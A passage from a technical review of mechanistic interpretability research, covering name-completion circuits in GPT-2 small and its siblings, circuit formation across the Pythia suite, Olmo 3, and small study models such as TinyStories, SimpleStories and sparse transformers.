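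It has since gained support from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each prompt in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using both name orders and 15 wordings. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order, and wording made no clear difference. One name mover received different signals in the two groups. When the answer came second, four heads tagged it as the second item of a pair, but when it came first, the signals were vaguer cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are suggestive at best, but the split does not depend on them. Two teams using different tools have now found the split in the same model. Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders, though their position signal implied a difference, since it has to mark a different place in each.

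Franco and colleagues also traced circuits in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, and found that they grouped by wording instead of name order. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences grouped first by name order and then by language. A model may therefore use several different circuits for what a researcher considers one task, and different models may divide the task differently.

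Even the object being given can affect whether the model completes the name correctly. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 small failed 93.3% of their prompts in which someone gave "the keys", against 7.5% of the rest. An SAE feature publicly labeled as relating to cryptographic keys was far more active on the failures than on the successes, which suggested that the model was confusing two kinds of key. But switching the feature off did not improve accuracy on those prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four of five runs with freshly generated prompts, a different feature ranked first.

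Their overall accuracy of 79.7% isn't directly comparable to the 99.3% in the original study. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a success only if the first word the model wrote was the right name, while Wang and colleagues checked only whether the right name scored higher than the other name. A model that continues "gave the keys to" with "the" fails the first test but can still pass the second, and this difference may fully explain the keys effect.

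### Sentences that should defeat the rule

A harder test is to change the sentence so that the rule gives no answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by inserting "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John giving away the drink. Both names then occur twice, so dropping repeated names leaves no name. In a longer version, Mary occurs three times. They measured the logit difference for the whole model and for the published circuit on its own, using 200 prompts of each kind.

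| Mentions of the right name | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model's performance fell, as expected, though with two mentions it still gave "Mary" the higher probability about 89% of the time. The circuit's performance barely fell, and on the longest sentences it did more than twice as well as the full model.

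Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test itself. To run the circuit alone, an experimenter blocks every path outside it. In the original sentences, only the second "John" matters to the duplicate-token heads, so the published circuit includes a path from that word only. In the new sentences, the second "Mary" should set off the same heads. It does have an effect in the whole model, where one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two repeated names. But the isolated circuit can detect only John's repetition, because the path from the second "Mary" is blocked. It therefore gets the right answer every time, for a reason unrelated to how the model works.

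They then searched for circuits again, using the new sentences. Both new circuits contained every component of the original and added connections from the extra words. The circuit for two mentions shared 92% of its connections with the original, and the one for three mentions shared 85%. The list of heads therefore seems to apply well beyond the sentences that produced it. But the rule that the heads supposedly carry out, "drop any name that occurs twice", cannot explain why the model still usually answers "Mary" when both names occur twice.

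### Counting heads in six models

All of this concerns one set of weights. To find out how much of it depends on the particular training run, He, Wu and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five sibling models in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026). Stanford's Mistral project trained the siblings with one recipe and five different seeds. All six models do the task with between 98.9% and 99.8% accuracy.

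He and his colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in which name recurs, such as one ending "John gave a drink to" and one ending "Mary gave a drink to". They ran the model on the first sentence, but at the final word they replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads with the same heads' outputs on the second sentence. The swap succeeds if the model now prefers the second sentence's answer. They defined circuit size as the number of heads in the smallest set for which the swap succeeds on more than a threshold share of pairs.

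For each model, they took the 14 most influential heads and tested all 16,384 possible subsets on 2,048 pairs of sentences. They also tested all 144 heads individually and in every possible pair, so that they would not miss a small set outside the 14.

| Model | Accuracy | Success of best pair | Success of best three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
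| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads and every sibling needs two. At 95%, GPT-2 small needs four, while siblings that differ only in seed need two or three. Four is the minimum using only GPT-2 small's 14 candidate heads, and a set of three that includes a head outside those 14 might also reach the threshold.

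He et al. counted far fewer heads (two, three or four) than the 26 in the published circuit because they wanted the fewest that are enough to change the answer. Wang et al. wanted all the heads that take part, including spares. He et al. also swapped heads only at the final word, so their count excludes the heads that detect the repetition, which act at earlier words. And a swap leaves the rest of the model running. If the S-inhibition heads receive the signal to avoid Mary instead of John, the name movers respond as they normally would and don't need to be swapped too. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set was three of the four published S-inhibition heads, which confirms the older circuit by a different method.

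GPT-2 small differs from its siblings in more than the seed. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on its own collection of web pages, which it never released, while Stanford trained the siblings on OpenWebText, a public imitation. The siblings also have a slightly different design, dividing the attention scores in each layer by the layer's number, counting from one. Any of these differences could be why GPT-2 small needs an extra head. Only differences among the five siblings can be put down to the seed, and at the 90% threshold all five need the same number of heads.

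The counts also exaggerate some differences and hide others. GPT-2 small's best three heads pass the 90% threshold by half a percentage point. If He and colleagues had set it at 91%, GPT-2 small would have needed four heads, and two of the siblings would have needed three. The success of the best pair is more informative. It is 46.6% in GPT-2 small and at least 90.5% in every sibling, and this gap does not depend on the threshold. The best pairs in the siblings all combine a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10, whereas GPT-2 small's best three heads are all in layers 7 and 8. The siblings may rely more on something like a name mover, but the counts are not enough to establish that.

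A single model's circuit size can even change during training. He and colleagues followed the model with seed 21 through its last 200,000 steps, while its accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. At the 95% threshold, its circuit size went from two to three and back to two, although the success of its best pair only moved between 93.7% and 96.3%.

Results this close to a threshold take a lot of evidence to establish. He and colleagues developed a test that limits the risk of a false claim to 5%, and showed that the number of swaps it needs grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold. Establishing that three heads are enough in GPT-2 small typically took 93,916 swaps, while establishing that two are enough in the model with seed 81 took 391. The usual practice is to try each candidate set on a batch of prompts. This accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point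 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000. A circuit size published without an error estimate may well be off by a head.

Results are similar for larger models and other tasks. He and colleagues ran the swap test on seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. On name completion at the 90% threshold, they could determine the exact number of heads needed only for the smallest model, which needs three. The largest needs between two and seven. To recall capital cities, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters need exactly three, two and three heads, respectively, although all three are nearly perfect at the task. So the number of heads does not simply rise with model size, and it cannot be guessed from accuracy.

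### What recurs across models

If the heads differ, other parts of the model may stay the same. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024), an early search for such parts, compared single neurons in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 models trained with the same recipe from five different seeds. It looked for neurons in different models that were active on the same words across 100 million tokens of text. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had such counterparts. Many of these had a clear function, such as making a head less active or raising the scores of one set of words.

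Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked instead for directions in the model's vectors, regardless of which heads or neurons produce them. The method picks directions along which the activity varies a lot and the output is sensitive to the variation. A small set of directions counts as a core if the model can still do the task with only those directions left and fails when they are removed. Schiffman applied the method to six models: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and three sizes of GPT-2. The largest model has 32 billion parameters.

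For the choice between "is" and "are", the core in each model was a single direction. Flipping the activity along it reversed the choice. With the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. GPT-2 medium wrote that "all men is created equal". Schiffman then compared how strongly different models represented singular or plural on the same prompts. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Some agreement is unavoidable, since every model that chooses the correct verb must distinguish singular from plural. But the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman controlled for whether the nouns in each prompt were singular or plural, and a single direction might not have been enough.

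Name completion was more complicated. Looking only at the final word, Schiffman found directions that could carry the answer, but removing them left the behaviour largely intact, which recalls the backup name movers. A core was necessary for the behaviour only if it covered both the second mention of the repeated name and the final word. Together the two parts took up 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model, or at most 4.8% of the vector's width. Flipping either part alone reversed the answer in all six models. The first part was between a quarter and half of the way through the layers, and the second was about three quarters of the way through or later. In GPT-2 small, that is roughly where Wang and colleagues had found heads that detect repetition and heads that move names.

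Schiffman also fitted a linear rule that predicts what will change at the final word from a change at the repeated name. Within one model, the rule explained 77% of the change on average. It explained 60% when applied to a different model. Applying it to a different model requires a translation between the two models' vectors, and a flexible enough translation could create agreement where there is none. As evidence against this, the rule explained nothing when Schiffman scrambled the matching between the models.

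These results are compatible with the head counts of He and colleagues. Because many components add to the same vector, one model may build a direction with two heads where another uses four. Small networks that Schiffman trained from different seeds are an extreme example. Their weights had almost nothing in common and their cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but a change of coordinates made the cores match almost exactly.

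The bet that Wang and colleagues made in 2022 was therefore partly right. Their broad account, in which the model detects the repeated name and then steers the final word away from it, seems to hold in models up to 250 times the size of GPT-2 small. But researchers who want to know which attention heads carry out these steps in Gemma, or even in a sibling of GPT-2 small, still have to identify them in that model.

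## The Pythia suite: many sizes, saved checkpoints and repeated seeds

Researchers can find the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, but they cannot see when those heads formed or what text the model had trained on by then, because OpenAI released only the finished model. EleutherAI built the Pythia suite for questions like these.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) set three requirements for a suite of models meant for scientific work. Anyone should be able to download the models and their training data. Researchers should be able to link each saved checkpoint to the exact text the model had trained on by then. The models should also span a wide range of sizes while sharing one design. None of the six existing families they checked met all three requirements. GPT-Neo did best on checkpoints, with 30 per model, while GPT-2 had one.

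### Sixteen models and 2,464 checkpoints

The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. That makes 16 models. Each trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, so the total was

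1,024 × 2,048 × 143,000 ≈ 300 billion tokens.

EleutherAI saved a checkpoint of every model before training began, then during training at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. This gives 1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints per model, or 2,464 across 16 models. In November 2023 it added models with 14 million and 31 million parameters at some researchers' request, according to a copy of the project's changelog on Ecosyste.ms.

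Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. Small models usually train on small batches, but they trained theirs on the same large batches as the 12-billion-parameter model. Every model also runs the attention heads and the feed-forward block of a layer in parallel, which people generally advise against below 6 billion parameters. The team expected these choices to make the small models perform worse and was surprised when they did as well as models of the same size from OPT, another public family.

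Pythia models of different sizes also differ in other ways. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, is about eight times higher for the 70-million-parameter model than for the largest. The 1-billion model has 16 layers with 8 attention heads each, while the smaller 410-million model has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Researchers therefore can't attribute a difference between these two models to the number of parameters alone.

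### Rerunning the end of training

Suppose somebody wants to know whether a model links certain jobs with "he" because of the pronouns in its training text. Testing the finished model can show that the link exists, but not what caused it. Comparing it with a model trained on other text doesn't help much, because the two texts will differ in many ways besides their pronouns.

Biderman and colleagues used Pythia's saved checkpoints to test how pronouns in the training data affect gender bias. They took a checkpoint with 7% of training left, about 21 billion tokens, and repeated the rest of the training on the same text in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. The original run, which differed only in its pronouns, served as the control. They did this at four model sizes and tested the models on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone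 with a particular occupation. At every size, the retrained model favoured the stereotyped pronoun less than the original did. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. A second test also showed less bias, but its scores varied so much during training that the team couldn't tell whether the models or the test were unstable.

Because the order of the training text is known, the team could also test whether a passage's position in training affects memorisation. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, memorised passages occurred at a steady rate throughout training, though several members of the team had expected more of them late in training. So a developer can't keep a model from memorising a sensitive document by placing it early.

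### Fifty runs, two of them bad

The original suite has only one training run for each model size and version of the data, so researchers cannot use it to separate the effects of the training recipe from chance variation in a single run. To do that, they need additional runs that differ only in their seed.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, supplied them. They trained nine more models at each of the five smallest sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints. With the originals, that makes ten runs per size. They stopped at 410 million because of the cost. Earlier releases were narrower: Stanford's GPT-2 siblings come in two sizes, and the MultiBERTs release has intermediate checkpoints for only 5 of its 25 runs. Another team had trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design, but kept the checkpoints private.

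In these runs, the seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the documents before the software cuts them into passages, so changing it gives a model differently cut passages in a different order. Comparing runs that differ only in seed can therefore show that a result varies, but not whether the starting weights or the order of the text caused the variation.

Average test scores were similar across seeds, but individual answers differed, so two models with the same score can get quite different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, the kappa between models with different seeds was about 0.5. On a test with four options per question, two models that spread their answers evenly would agree 25% of the time by chance,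 and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they agree on 62.5% of questions.

In two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, training error spiked and test scores dropped suddenly. The other eight runs at that size were fine. Someone who had only seed 3 could easily have mistaken its problems for a property of all models that size.

Mislabelled models can undermine comparisons between seeds, just as mislabelled stocks cause trouble for microbiologists. According to Pythia Paths, an independent website that documents the suite, the download pages for the standard 14-million and 31-million-parameter models held the wrong models until late February 2026. Those had been trained on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. The models for the nine new seeds at each size were trained on the ordinary Pile, so any comparison with the original download before then probably involved different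 training data as well as different seeds.

### When circuits form and who carries them

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) published the first large study of how circuits develop across Pythia's sizes, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, before the extra seeds were available. They looked for circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four tasks: completing a name, choosing a gendered pronoun, finishing a range of years and making a verb agree with its subject. Their automatic method estimated how much the output would change if each connection carried activity from a contrasting sentence. It then kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

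Components appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Most models formed induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and the models began to complete names correctly at about the same time or just after. The two largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, learned to complete names at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

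The heads performing a task could change later in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head specialised in giving the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 acquired it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

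Tigges and colleagues used path patching on the name-completion circuit to test whether the method of solving the task had changed along with the heads. They checked three links: from the heads that detect repetition to the S-inhibition heads, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and from the name movers and their helpers to the output. For each link, they divided the effect of disabling the expected heads by the effect of disabling every head that could have contributed to it. The last link scored above 70% and the others generally above 50%, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores didn't shift much when heads swapped roles.

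That is decent evidence for a stable algorithm, though a score of 50% is compatible with many heads outside the expected groups. The 160-million-parameter model also differed in having no duplicate-token heads, relying instead on induction heads to detect the repetition. Heads that lower a name's score work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but they helped in Pythia because they lowered the wrong name's score. Circuits tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. He, Wu and colleagues found no simple rise with size in chat models, but they were counting the fewest heads that could flip an answer, which is a different quantity.

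Two things complicate the dates. Every model in the study met the same text at the same step, so they may have formed name movers together because of what was in the text around then. The other problem is the last stage of the model, which He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, examined. A token's logit is the product of the final vector h and a row of output weights w that belongs to that token. Training changes both, so between two checkpoints

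change in logit = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

The logit alone doesn't show whether the final vector or the output weights changed. He, Shen and colleagues gave the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from step 1,000 the words "The keys to the cabinet", and "is" scored higher than "are". When they multiplied the same final vector by the finished model's output weights, "are" scored higher. The vector already contained the information that "keys" is plural, but the output weights at step 1,000 didn't yet convert it into a higher score for "are".

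In Pythia the output weights reorganise mainly between steps 512 and 1,600, shortly before or during the period when Tigges and colleagues saw most components appear. Some of their scores for individual heads are calculated using the output weights, so a head may have formed earlier than its scores suggest. Their finding that models of different sizes end up with similar circuits is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on exact dates.

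Even Pythia's 154 checkpoints can be too few. Early in training, Pythia-160M does worse than chance at name completion for a time, but the released checkpoints are by then 1,000 steps apart, too far to show this phase properly. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face called teys7007 trained the model again from scratch for *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, saved it every 50 steps and found the low point at step 2,850.

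### Five ways for two circuits to match

Tigges and colleagues called circuits "consistent" across sizes, but the heads changed, one type of head was missing from the smallest circuit, and another had the opposite effect from the one it had in GPT-2 small. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), the cognitive scientist Sean Trott considers what has to match for circuits to count as consistent.

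Trott treats a single model in a study as a sample. A psychologist who tests 40 students wants to learn about people, and has to say which people the results apply to. Someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 usually wants to learn about language models, but nobody has worked out what a representative sample of them would be. Trott defines a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and any of the three could affect whether it has the circuit. Even if another model does have it, calling it "the same" circuit could mean five different things.

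| Correspondence | What the two models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Components that do the same job | Both have heads that copy the right name |
| Development | The point in training when the components form | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Position | The layer, counted from the start or as a fraction of the depth | The heads sit about halfway through the layers |
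| Relation | The way the components connect with others | The heads come just after heads that detect repetition |
| Configuration | A region or shape in the space of weights or activity | The heads' weights fall in the same region |

Trott thinks two circuits must at least share a function to count as the same, and that the other four criteria add detail and some confidence. Induction heads do well by this standard. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times in training, sit at similar relative depths and always work with an earlier head that attends to the previous token.

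Trott tested development and position on those earlier heads, the ones that attend to the previous token. For each head, the score was the average share of attention that went from a token to the one before it:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n.

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1. Trott ran nine seeds each of the 14-, 70-, 160- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models, 36 models in all, on sentences from ten short stories. For each model, Trott used 16 checkpoints, most from the first 1,000 training steps, and took the highest-scoring head at each checkpoint.

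Strong attention to the previous token emerged near step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve that predicted the score from the training step, ignoring size and seed, accounted for 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95). That figure is less precise than it sounds, because every curve is mainly one large rise and a shared time for that rise is enough to produce most of the R². There were also so few checkpoints after step 1,000 that the later part of the curve is only approximate. Scores did vary with size, though. In larger models they started rising earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher levels.

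Trott found that the heads' position was much less regular than the timing of their appearance. In the 14-million-parameter models, the heads tended to appear in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there were only weak signs of a peak in the middle layers.

This deals with one of the doubts about the earlier study. Trott's siblings trained on text in different orders and still formed these heads at about the same time, so the order of the text can't be the main reason for the timing, though the training schedule may be. All the Pythia models raise their learning rate from zero over roughly the first 2,000 steps, and the heads form during that rise. The models also share a batch size, so step 1,000 always corresponds to 2.1 billion tokens, and no experiment on the released Pythia models can separate the effect of the number of updates from that of the amount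 of text. Other model families can help. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) included the GPT-2 siblings alongside ten Pythia runs per size and reached the conclusion in its title, but it studied the models' outputs rather than their heads.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, found that position is an unreliable way to identify heads in general. They trained up to 50 siblings of each of 26 designs, the largest the size of GPT-2 small, and looked for each head's closest match in the same layer of every sibling. On a scale where 1 means identical, the attention patterns in one 8-layer design had an average similarity of 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.7 in layer 5. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Many middle-layer heads therefore had no close counterpart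 anywhere in the sibling. The vector that the heads add to was more stable than the heads themselves, which fits Schiffman's finding that models with different components can share directions.

Trott acknowledges that the test covers little. The largest model is tiny, at 410 million parameters, and looking one token back is about the simplest thing a head can do. The scores also come only from attention patterns, which show where a head gets its information. Trott never disabled a head to see whether the model needed it, so the test doesn't directly measure function. It does have one advantage over the scores that Tigges and colleagues used, because attention patterns don't pass through the output weights.

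Trott argues that the easy case had to come first, because if findings don't carry over between models trained with the same recipe, there is little hope for harder cases. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) has since studied a harder case, attention heads that help a model work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. These heads also began to form at similar points in training in one 14-million-parameter and one 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

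Another objection is that automatic tools may soon find the circuits in any model on request, so nobody would need to generalise. Trott replies that researchers would then have a huge number of circuits and would still need a way to describe how they differ and why. That seems right, although the task would then be to sort what the tools have found rather than to predict what an unexamined model contains.

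### A family built to order

Delbrück chose his seven phages from existing stocks, and researchers had to work out how the phages were related. The relationships among the Pythia models were documented from the start. If two of the models behave differently, the only possible causes are size and the settings that go with it, the version of the data, and the seed. A difference between T1 and T4 could come from almost anywhere in their two very different genomes.

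The phages, however, were more varied than the Pythia models. The seven T phages amount to about four kinds of virus, while the whole Pythia suite amounts to about one kind of language model. T1, T4 and T7 differ in size, structure and the way they copy their DNA, so a result that holds for all three holds across those differences. The Pythia models share one recipe, and a result that holds for all of them may depend on it. Convenience also shaped the suite, as it did the T set. Biderman and colleagues used only English text, partly because they didn't feel able to judge the quality of a multilingual collection.

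The closer match in phage research is Epstein and Edgar's collection of T4 mutants. Rerunning the last 7% of training with different pronouns is much like growing one of those mutants beside the ordinary phage to see what a single change does.

### What Olmo 3 adds and leaves out

Pythia's models are small and old, and they have only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The main successor is the Olmo series from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, which Ai2 released with their data, code, checkpoints and training logs. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 (Ai2, 2025).

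In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the whole "model flow". They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and questions, and then on long documents. They then trained separate versions to answer directly or to reason step by step before answering. Ai2 released the intermediate checkpoints and the data for these stages.

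| | Pythia, with the extra seeds | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | Ten, from 14 million to 12 billion | Two, 7 and 32 billion |
| Pretraining text | 300 billion tokens | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Checkpoints in the first 4 billion tokens | 12 | 1, before training starts |
| Base models per size | Ten up to 410 million | One |
| Later stages | None | Long documents, instructions, reasoning |

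Researchers can use Olmo 3 to study how later training changes a circuit, or how a model develops abilities that small Pythia models probably lack. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used seven pretraining checkpoints of each size to study whether models can detect concepts that an experimenter has inserted into their activity. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used all three stages of Olmo 3's base training, along with Pythia and GPT-2. Other groups have made similar releases. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model that uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for any one token, a design no Pythia model has. Its makers released checkpoints from every major stage.

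But Olmo 3 is nearly useless for studying the beginning of training. Its first checkpoint after step 0 is at step 1,000, when the 7-billion-parameter model had already trained on about 4 billion tokens and the larger one on about 8 billion. If heads that attend to the previous token form at 2 billion tokens in Olmo 3 too, they form between those two checkpoints. This is why He, Shen and colleagues chose Pythia for their main experiments and rejected nine other suites, including Olmo 3. They used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which has checkpoints from step 150, to check that the result wasn't peculiar to Pythia.

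Repeated seeds are harder to replace because they are expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost about $2.75 million, most of it for pretraining. Nine more pretraining runs would cost roughly $20 million at the same prices. So researchers who need models that differ only in their seed still use Pythia. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026), for example, relied on pairs of such Pythia models.

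However, the extra seeds are available only for models up to 410 million parameters, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out every Pythia model below that size because they performed too poorly. By that standard, only the 410-million-parameter size has both extra seeds and adequate performance, and two of its ten runs went wrong.

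## Models built for study: TinyStories and models with planted behaviours

The smallest Pythia models need little compute and are easy to analyse, but they write badly, so they contain less that is worth explaining. They may be too small for fluent English, or their training text may be too broad. It covers law, football, chemistry and much else, and a model with a few million weights may have few left for grammar once it has stored some facts. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) tested the second explanation by training small models on simpler text.

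### Stories from a list of 1,500 words

Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories that a child of three or four would understand. A language model given the same request many times writes much the same story, so they compiled a list of about 1,500 basic words and required each story to use a random verb, noun and adjective from it. Many requests also asked for a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending. In one story, which had to use "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and end badly, a girl decorates her room in an ancient house and thunder brings the roof down.

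Even very small models trained on these stories can write coherently. In one test prompt, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. In the continuation by a model with 28 million parameters, the soup is bitter, and Tom apologises and finds Jane some bread and cheese. In the continuation by GPT-2 XL, which is about 50 times as large, the soup is "too old" and Tom tells Jane that her soup should be fresh like her daughter. GPT-4 graded the models' stories. On one prompt, it gave a model with 1 million parameters 4 out of 10 for grammar and 3 for consistency, and a model with 8.3 million parameters 8 for both. GPT-4 had also helped to write the training stories, so it may have favoured a style close to its own.

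Training a TinyStories model usually takes less than a day on a single graphics processor, so researchers can train many and vary the design. Eldan and Li found signs that more layers help a model keep track of a story and that wider layers help it store facts.

Eldan and Li also examined the inside of their models. In a model with one layer and 16 attention heads, some heads always attended a fixed distance back. Others attended according to content. In one of these, "the" and "a" attended to the banana that the characters were looking for. In the model with 1 million parameters, one neuron was active when a story introduced its main character, whereas two neurons from GPT-2 XL had no apparent role. The comparison is limited, and Eldan and Li call it preliminary. They tested only a handful of neurons, all on 20 children's stories, so a GPT-2 XL neuron with a clear role in legal text or computer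 code would have appeared to have none.

### The stories' habits in the weights

Other researchers took up TinyStories because it let them design models that were easier to interpret. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), for example, describes a 22-million-parameter model meant to be interpretable rather than capable. But the stories are repetitive. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) found that 59% of them contain the phrase "once upon a time". The dataset also has duplicates, stray characters from encoding errors and some graphic violence.

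Finke and colleagues made a replacement for TinyStories called SimpleStories, with about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese. They specified each story's topic, theme, style and narrative feature, as well as the initial letter and part of speech of its first word. The most common four-word phrase in the English set, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5% of stories. The specifications also serve as labels, so a researcher can test whether a model's activity predicts a story's topic. But the labels are rough. When GPT-4o-mini read stories and chose from the lists of possible topics and styles, it picked the specified topic 49% of the time and the specified style 14.5% of the time.

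To see whether the repetition affects the models, Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on each set. The weights of these models directly show how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link ran from the marker that opens a text to "once". Roughly 6% to 10% of the unusually strong links involved the stray characters. A researcher who found such links without knowing the training text could easily mistake them for facts about language models.

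The largest SimpleStories model, with 35 million parameters, also got better grades for its writing than a TinyStories model with 68 million. Much of that gain came from a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens that suited the stories. When Finke and colleagues gave their model GPT-2's vocabulary instead, its coherence score was 26.7 points lower on a 100-point scale.

### A language model with known parts

When an SAE reports a feature, researchers usually can't check whether the model really uses it. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 models on TinyStories to get around this. In most of them, the feed-forward block computes

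output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x)).

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest of the rest. In the main model, each block has 8,192 neurons, and at most 8 are active at once. Each block's output is therefore a sum of at most 8 vectors. Researchers can read these vectors from the weights and use them as the correct answer when testing a method for finding the block's parts.

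The neurons are fairly easy to describe. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to guess which new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for random guessing. Small sets of neurons also explain single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons alone produce 95% of that.

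Korznikov and colleagues used the model to compare an SAE, which works from the block's output alone, with a transcoder, which learns to produce the output from the block's input. For each true vector, they found the closest vector each tool had learned and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way. The transcoder averaged 0.71 and the SAE 0.47, and the transcoder also scored higher with other settings and seeds.

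However, the test suits the transcoder. A transcoder has almost the same formula as the block, including the TopK step, and Korznikov and colleagues gave both tools the true number of neurons and the true K. In Llama or Gemma, the feed-forward blocks have a different formula, and nobody knows the right values for either setting. The result is good evidence that transcoders recover parts of this kind when a model has them, but weaker evidence about which tool to trust on a model that may not have them.

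In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block, with no limit on how many neurons could be active, to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 sparse neurons. Researchers suspect the same kind of combining has happened in ordinary models whose neurons respond to unrelated things.

### Taking apart all the weights

Some researchers want to account for every weight in a model, and small models are the obvious place to begin. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

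W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece of the matrix responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes along one direction in its output, u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Training encourages only a few pieces to matter for any given input. A researcher should then be able to remove the others, fully or partly and in any combination, and leave the output almost unchanged. To enforce this, the method searches for the removals that change the output most and trains the pieces to reduce that change.

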